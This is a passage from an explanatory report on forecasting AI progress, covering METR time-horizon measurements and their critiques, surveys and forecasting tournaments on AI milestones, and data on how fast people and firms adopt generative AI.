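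In early 2026 it was reasonable to doubt the acceleration. METR estimates a system's horizon using both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the suite. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this left METR without a firm upper limit for the model, so the apparent speed-up might have been a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. The noise affects the exact horizon of each new model more than the upward direction of the trend. The low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 1.7 times the central estimate for Opus 4.5 from less than half a year earlier.

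A saturated task suite can also produce a false S-curve. If its longest tasks take people a few days, it cannot measure longer horizons, so the plotted points flatten once a system completes every task, even if later systems are much better. The November update therefore added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tested for acceleration with a different measure, its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, using the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that two joined straight lines fitted the best scores over time better than one line did, with a bend in April 2024. The index had risen by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 after it. The same test on METR's horizons showed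 a smaller speed-up, of about 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

The index's points have no everyday meaning, so it is unclear how much more useful a 15-point gain makes a model. Searching for the best place to bend a trend line also tends to produce a bend somewhere. But the two measures use largely different tasks and both show faster progress from 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is less likely to explain the speedup.

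The latest test covers one company, Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Measured on Epoch AI's index, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

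### Whether an hour is a steady unit

All these forecasts assume that a doubling of the horizon means about the same thing at every length. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

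$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α_j is the ability of system j, and f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. The function f is the same for every system and can take any shape as long as it never decreases. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, since two tasks that take people an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

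The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out data, the new curves predicted success better than METR's.

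In the middle of METR's chart, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to more than 30 minutes for the leading systems in late 2024 or early 2025. Much of that rise covered the flat stretch, where small gains in ability add many minutes. The later growth, from 50 minutes to more than 16 hours, came where f is close to a straight line, so the flat stretch can't account for the faster doubling since early 2025. The curve is less certain for the longest tasks, because there are few of them and METR often had to estimate how long they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself, and their model does not use release dates.

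METR's formula also shows that the exponential shape depends partly on the unit. It relates ability to the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. On Epoch AI's index, the same progress would appear as a straight line. The choice of unit doesn't affect the test of the sigmoid, which predicted a ceiling in hours that later models exceeded.

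Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times, and found the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Only an error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR might have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

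*How to game the METR plot* also points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in the length range that mattered most for the leading models, so getting one or two more right raised a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity competitions and machine learning exercises, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train their models on. On this view, the chart tracks progress on the kinds of work companies train for, and horizons for other kinds may lag. The larger suite reduced the small-sample problem but still consists mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

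### Shorter horizons in real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a computer can score the results, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and standards that are hard to specify. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers with no knowledge of the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

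Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizons at 80 percent success with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI, and argues that the gap is large enough to mislead forecasters. For matching models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, compared with central estimates of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

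Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's index, not from a METR measurement, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The 80 percent threshold also makes the comparison very sensitive to tasks that no system could complete, for example because an employee left out necessary information. If a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, a perfect system would score only 80 percent, and a system that made any mistakes on the rest would have no 80 percent horizon.

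The gap looks smaller at a 50 percent success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with more than 16 hours on METR's suite for a model that came out months earlier. Success also varied a lot with the type of work. The agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

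Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If that lasts, forecasters who use METR's doubling time will overestimate how quickly AI can take on whole research projects. The data cover only a few months at one company, though, and employees may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of these figures, measures the agents' effect on the company's research in several other ways, including code changed and experiments run.

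In its November update, METR looked for the same weakness by adding tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

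One likely cause is the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check, so it works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing which research question to pursue, because success may take months to show and people may disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

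Models are also improving at judgment. On the test-design task, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These grades have no unit, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate a doubling time or fit an S-curve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

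## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI milestones

People remember the predictions of Hanson, Brooks and Marcus partly because the three men were well known, so their record can't show how well forecasters in general have predicted AI progress. Surveys and tournaments are better evidence because the organisers collect every participant's answer before anyone knows the outcome. Since 2016, thousands of AI researchers and hundreds of practised forecasters have taken part. Most groups underestimated how fast AI's performance would improve, especially in mathematics. Some of the reasons they gave resemble stage-model arguments, but the clearest appeal to an S-curve led forecasters to expect too much progress.

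### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers three times with nearly the same questions. They published the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the latest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the latest survey, 15 percent of the researchers they could reach responded.

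| Survey | Whom they asked | Responses | Year by which human-level AI had even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | 2047 |

The last column is based on a question about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Each person's answer consisted of three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answer and averaged the distributions.

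The answers depended heavily on the wording. Half of the respondents received a probability, such as 50 percent, and named a year, while the other half received a year and named a probability. In 2023 the first group gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which is nearly the same event. Respondents put that at 2116, about 70 years after their date for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have pictured firms adopting the machines despite being told not to, which would have added a long adoption lag to their estimates.

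Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters who have already accounted for the available evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. One large revision can be a fair response to unexpected progress, but it also means that researchers had not predicted that progress. The dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

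Mathematics gives the clearest check on the 2023 answers. Respondents put even odds on AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2045, and on it solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Ajeya Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. Cotra thinks the mathematics, though not the writing, is now good enough for a top journal. If so, AI reached the first milestone in about three years instead of 22.

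Respondents were also wrong about the order in which AI would reach milestones. They expected that in 17 years a robot would be able to wire a new house, sooner than AI could publish theorems, but robots are still far from wiring houses. Their errors on software were probably much smaller. They gave a 50% chance that AI would build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, and by early 2026 agents had already written a C compiler, a harder job.

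Grace and colleagues asked mostly for dates and probabilities, so the surveys contain little about how respondents reasoned. Most respondents said progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it. So an assumption of steady progress, like the one in Hanson's formula, probably doesn't explain their late dates.

### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each test and predicted scores for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) writes in *AI forecasting one year in* that such forecasters typically use methods such as base rates, reference classes and trend extrapolation.

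The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. They had not expected scores to pass 50 percent until 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on a video-recognition test and slightly slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

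The MATH result came from a single system, Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7 percent and the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters predicted gradual growth, but the score jumped, as performance did for many of the technologies that Sood and colleagues studied. The forecasters were arguably far too sure that no jump would come.

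Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so Steinhardt checked the result against forecasts made without that limit. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had seen only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts were aggressive, and at least one person had told his research group that the MATH dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any existing system.

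A reader who commented on Steinhardt's results suggested the early record of other benchmarks as a better reference class. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the paper that introduced it. The reader proposed this after seeing the outcome, and one example can't show how common such jumps are. Still, it shows that a forecaster using base rates could have assigned substantial probability to a score of 50 percent.

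Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. He combined trends with a list of specific ways systems might improve, such as larger models and more training on mathematical text, and estimated how many points each would add. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt notes that two forecasts are a small sample. He also found that he had left out one source of improvement, the extra data that developers use to train larger models.

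### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proved accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written explanations.

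By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
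| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Specialists may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about their own field. The climate forecasts suggest optimism. Climate specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the specialists' forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

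The climate errors also show that the forecasters did not underestimate the pace of technology in general. Someone who assumed one typical pace for all new technologies could have overestimated progress on hydrogen and underestimated it on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in either group did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than typical individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes part of the rules' success to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't mean that the trend rule would have predicted Minerva.

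The longer-range forecasts were later and less consistent. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median AI specialist in 2046, though only nine specialists answered. To count as advanced, a system had to pass a two-hour conversation test against sceptical judges, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn one difficult Atari game quickly. Superforecasters also gave a 21 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Yet in a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions differ, but as in the researcher surveys, changing the question changed the forecasts by decades.

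#### The reasons the teams recorded

Each team summarized its arguments, and Hadshar collected the summaries. Teams that expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress. One wrote that AI research "has been massively successful over the past several decades" and saw no clear sign of a slowdown. Others noted that progress had already beaten earlier predictions. Steinhardt quotes one participant who read about his first-year results and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress."

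Two of the arguments for later dates resemble the reasoning behind stage models. One was that people impressed by recent results were giving too little weight to "the longer view", which uses AI's own history as a reference class. The other was that scaling laws might stop holding, so that further progress would need new breakthroughs, much like a performance S-curve nearing its ceiling. Neither argument depends on how long other technologies took to mature. Participants offered these arguments for the distant milestones, so these arguments can't fully explain the errors in the MATH and MMLU forecasts, which looked only two years ahead.

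### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This implies much faster progress than the 2023 researchers had expected.

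*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizons. The questions used the 80 percent success rate, at which the best system then had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

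Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. The experts' median forecast was therefore close to a continuation of the old trend, and it fell short for the same reason the trend did. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027. Superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The median expert thus expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, although METR had seen no sign of this in its data.

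By 2026 superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts. They also put AGI slightly earlier, with a median of 2047 against 2050. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the summer of 2025, when the panel first rated it on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the expected rating for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Where the panel's forecasts changed, they shifted towards faster progress, as in the surveys of researchers.

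The AGI dates are harder to interpret because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which makes the answer partly a forecast of other people's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after readers found an error involving another question framed this way. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary of a different survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full results did. Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter.

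### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expect AI to advance quickly have made dated forecasts too. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
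|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
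| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021, and only the Cybench forecast was far too low. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to 72 percent, so participants who answered later could take those scores into account.

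SWE-bench was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some participants predicted about 90 percent, arguing that scores usually climb quickly to saturation once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve". An S-curve was a reasonable choice because a benchmark has a known ceiling, but these participants overestimated how fast scores would approach it. On RE-Bench, some participants instead predicted scores above the maximum implied by the survey's notes.

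Participants' largest error was underestimating revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The $4.7 billion starting figure was also out of date, as the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Participants overestimated public concern. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue in 2025, which did not happen.

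Cotra, who placed third of the 421, made the same kinds of error. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use.

#### Greenblatt's fastest scenario

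Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments that AI progress would be very fast in 2025. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was faster than the historical rate, but not by much, and that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. He suspected that much of the speed-up might have been a single jump when o3 came out.

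Six months later his scenario looked less extreme. METR's estimates passed eight hours between Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about half a year after the date in his fastest case. He had been right that his fastest scenario failed, but he had lowered his expectations for the next few years because of a lull that ended within months.

#### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

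On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent range of 15 to about 40. She set this a little above the historical trend in case progress had sped up. On 5 March she judged the forecast much too low. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, in at least some attempts, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She now expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody may ever be able to score either forecast properly.

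Others who expected fast progress were also moving their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In about three months, his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new measurements.

Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave one task in each pair an 80 percent chance by the end of 2026 and the harder one a 20 percent chance. In August she scored them with the help of two AI models:

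| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding one, or a text adventure as good as the best | Not done |
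| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

With more than four months left, she estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The journal paper counts only "in spirit" because several people told her that AI could find the results but not explain them well enough to write the paper.

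Logistics was roughly on schedule, and mathematics was far ahead. Cotra attributed the gap in the wedding task to AI's poor reliability and judgment, and reasoned that companies would already be selling such a service if AI could do it. She warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Her 30 to 50 percent figure may therefore overstate how far AI was ahead of her expectations on less clearly defined work.

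## Observed deployment: how long AI has taken to reach products and users

Most of the survey questions asked when AI would be able to do something, not how soon people and firms would adopt it. Some evidence on adoption already exists, because generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, has been on the mass market for four years. Consumers adopted it faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Firms have been slower, and workers use it for only a small part of their working hours. Driverless cars and AI that reads medical scans have changed ordinary life much more slowly than some prominent people expected.

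### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. By October 2019, 28 months later, Google was using a transformer called BERT to help interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and GitHub began selling Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model, in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, five years and five months after the transformer paper. Anthropic and OpenAI released the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in the first half of 2025, almost eight years after the paper.

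The final delay before ChatGPT's release was mostly not technical. OpenAI adapted it from a model that had finished training early in 2022, and the new part for the public was a free chat window. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024.

Since August 2024, researchers have asked about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter whether they use generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its FRED database. In the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6 percent in August 2024 to 61.8 percent in May 2026.

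Gross and colleagues ended their timelines for older technologies when the number in use reached 20 percent of its peak. Generative AI use can't peak above 100 percent of adults, so it reached that threshold no later than when 20 percent of adults used it. Use had passed 20 percent by August 2024, at most seven years after the transformer. The fastest technology in their sample, the liquid-crystal television, took 20 years.

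### Starting the clock earlier

The transformer is a recent design in a long line of neural networks. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed a perceptron learning to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains a network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Developers still use it. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current AI boom.

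| Start of the clock | Years to ChatGPT (2022) | Years to use by 45% of US working-age adults (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | 64 | 66 |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 36 | 38 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 10 | 12 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 5 | 7 |

AI was nearly as slow as the car, which took 69 years, if the count starts at the perceptron, and a little slower than the 32-year median if it starts at backpropagation. Gross and colleagues count from the first laboratory prototype, but that rule doesn't settle which start date to use, because Rosenblatt's perceptron was a prototype of a neural network but not of anything that writes text.

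The long lags also leave out earlier products. At Bell Labs in 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s machines based on their work were reading more than a tenth of American cheques. A grader using technology readiness levels in 1998 could have put neural networks at level 9 for reading cheques and near the bottom of the scale for holding a conversation.

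### Against the computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their survey to compare generative AI with older technologies. They took a question that the US government began asking workers in 1984, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI". They measure time from each technology's first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC of August 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for generative AI. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network, NSFNet, and allowed the internet to carry commercial traffic.

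In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Only 25 percent used a computer for their job three years after the IBM PC's release. By May 2026, the share using generative AI at work was 45.2 percent, a level that computers reached only in the early 1990s. The gap is wider outside work, where 34 percent used generative AI after two years, compared with 5 percent who used a computer after three. Generative AI reached 60 percent of Americans in three and a half years, compared with about seven for the internet.

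The result depends somewhat on the start dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They note that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and starting there would make the computer's adoption look even slower. Starting generative AI in 2020, when developers got access to GPT-3, would put its 41 percent at year five, still ahead of the computer. The estimates also changed between versions. The working paper put overall use in late 2024 at 39 percent and found adoption at work about as fast as the computer's. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), gives 45 percent and finds adoption at work faster than the computer's.

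Low cost probably explains much of the speed of adoption. A computer in 1984 was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Bick, Blandin and Deming infer that technologies adopted at equal rates may not be equally beneficial, since people will try something free even if it helps them only a little.

Generative AI adoption has not looked much like a single logistic curve so far. From August 2024 to May 2026 it rose by about ten percentage points a year. With a ceiling of 100 percent, that corresponds to a logistic slope of 0.4 per year, at which adoption takes ten years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Extended backwards, the same curve puts adoption at 12 percent in early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so adoption must have risen sharply in 2023 and then slowed. An S-curve fitted to the first year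 would therefore have predicted saturation much too early.

### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve. This implies a rise from roughly 6 percent of firms to roughly 10 percent.

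The Bureau then broadened the question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate jumped to about 17 percent. The new wording added more to the rate than a year of actual growth had. The change mattered most in manufacturing, where the reported rate more than doubled, presumably because many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line.

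Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the Bureau's data, shows the broader measure rising from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again, this time because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name made little difference, with the next two readings at 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

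AI use varies by firm size and sector. In Willison's averages of six surveys up to early October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of firms with one to four. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in May at 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and about 14 percent in retail.

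Firms have forecast their own short-term adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen finds that adoption in June matched this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the survey rounds from November 2025 to January 2026, firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. From mid-May to late July 2026, it was between 20.6 and 21.8 percent. Firms' six-month forecasts were more accurate than S-curves and stage durations have been over years, though forecasting six months ahead is also much easier.

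Firms' longer-term forecasts give less support to the expectation of steady growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) summarises a survey of executives in seven countries. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years, and firms in most of the countries expect their use of generative AI to fall. These forecasts can't be checked until 2029.

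### Why "uses it" and "uses it every day" give different speeds

At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have found a figure for American adoption at work anywhere between 12 and 78 percent.

| Measure, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI every workday last week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by their number of employees | 32% |
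| Workers who used generative AI for work at least once last week | 35% |
| Workers who say they use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI of any kind, according to executives | 78% |

Allen attributes much of the spread to what researchers count. Most American firms are tiny, but most people work for large ones, so adoption measured as a share of firms will be lower than adoption measured as a share of workers. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only about a quarter of the gap to the 78 percent that executives report. The rest must come from how researchers phrase the questions, whom they ask, and what the respondents count as use. Allen suggests that people answering the Census Bureau may still have substantial uses in mind,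 and that executives may feel pressure to say that they use AI.

How fast adoption appears to be also depends on the measure. Trying a chatbot once, which is free and takes a minute, is enough to count as "any use". Daily use at work requires a job with enough suitable tasks, an employer that allows it and confidence in the answers. "Any use" therefore rises earlier and faster than "daily use", so the same technology has two different S-curves.

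Daily use of AI at work rose by 2.9 percentage points in the year to November 2025, to 12 percent. If it keeps adding 2.9 points a year, it will reach 45 percent in about 2037, and if it keeps growing by 32 percent a year, it will get there in about 2030. Use of any kind had reached 45 percent by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. On these projections, daily use at work would take about eight to fourteen years from that release. A forecaster who says that AI spreads in two years and one who says that it spreads in a decade may be using different measures from the same survey.

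The share of work hours assisted by AI is a stricter measure of adoption than the share of workers who use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week by the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2 percent in late summer 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If users work average hours, it assists them for about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

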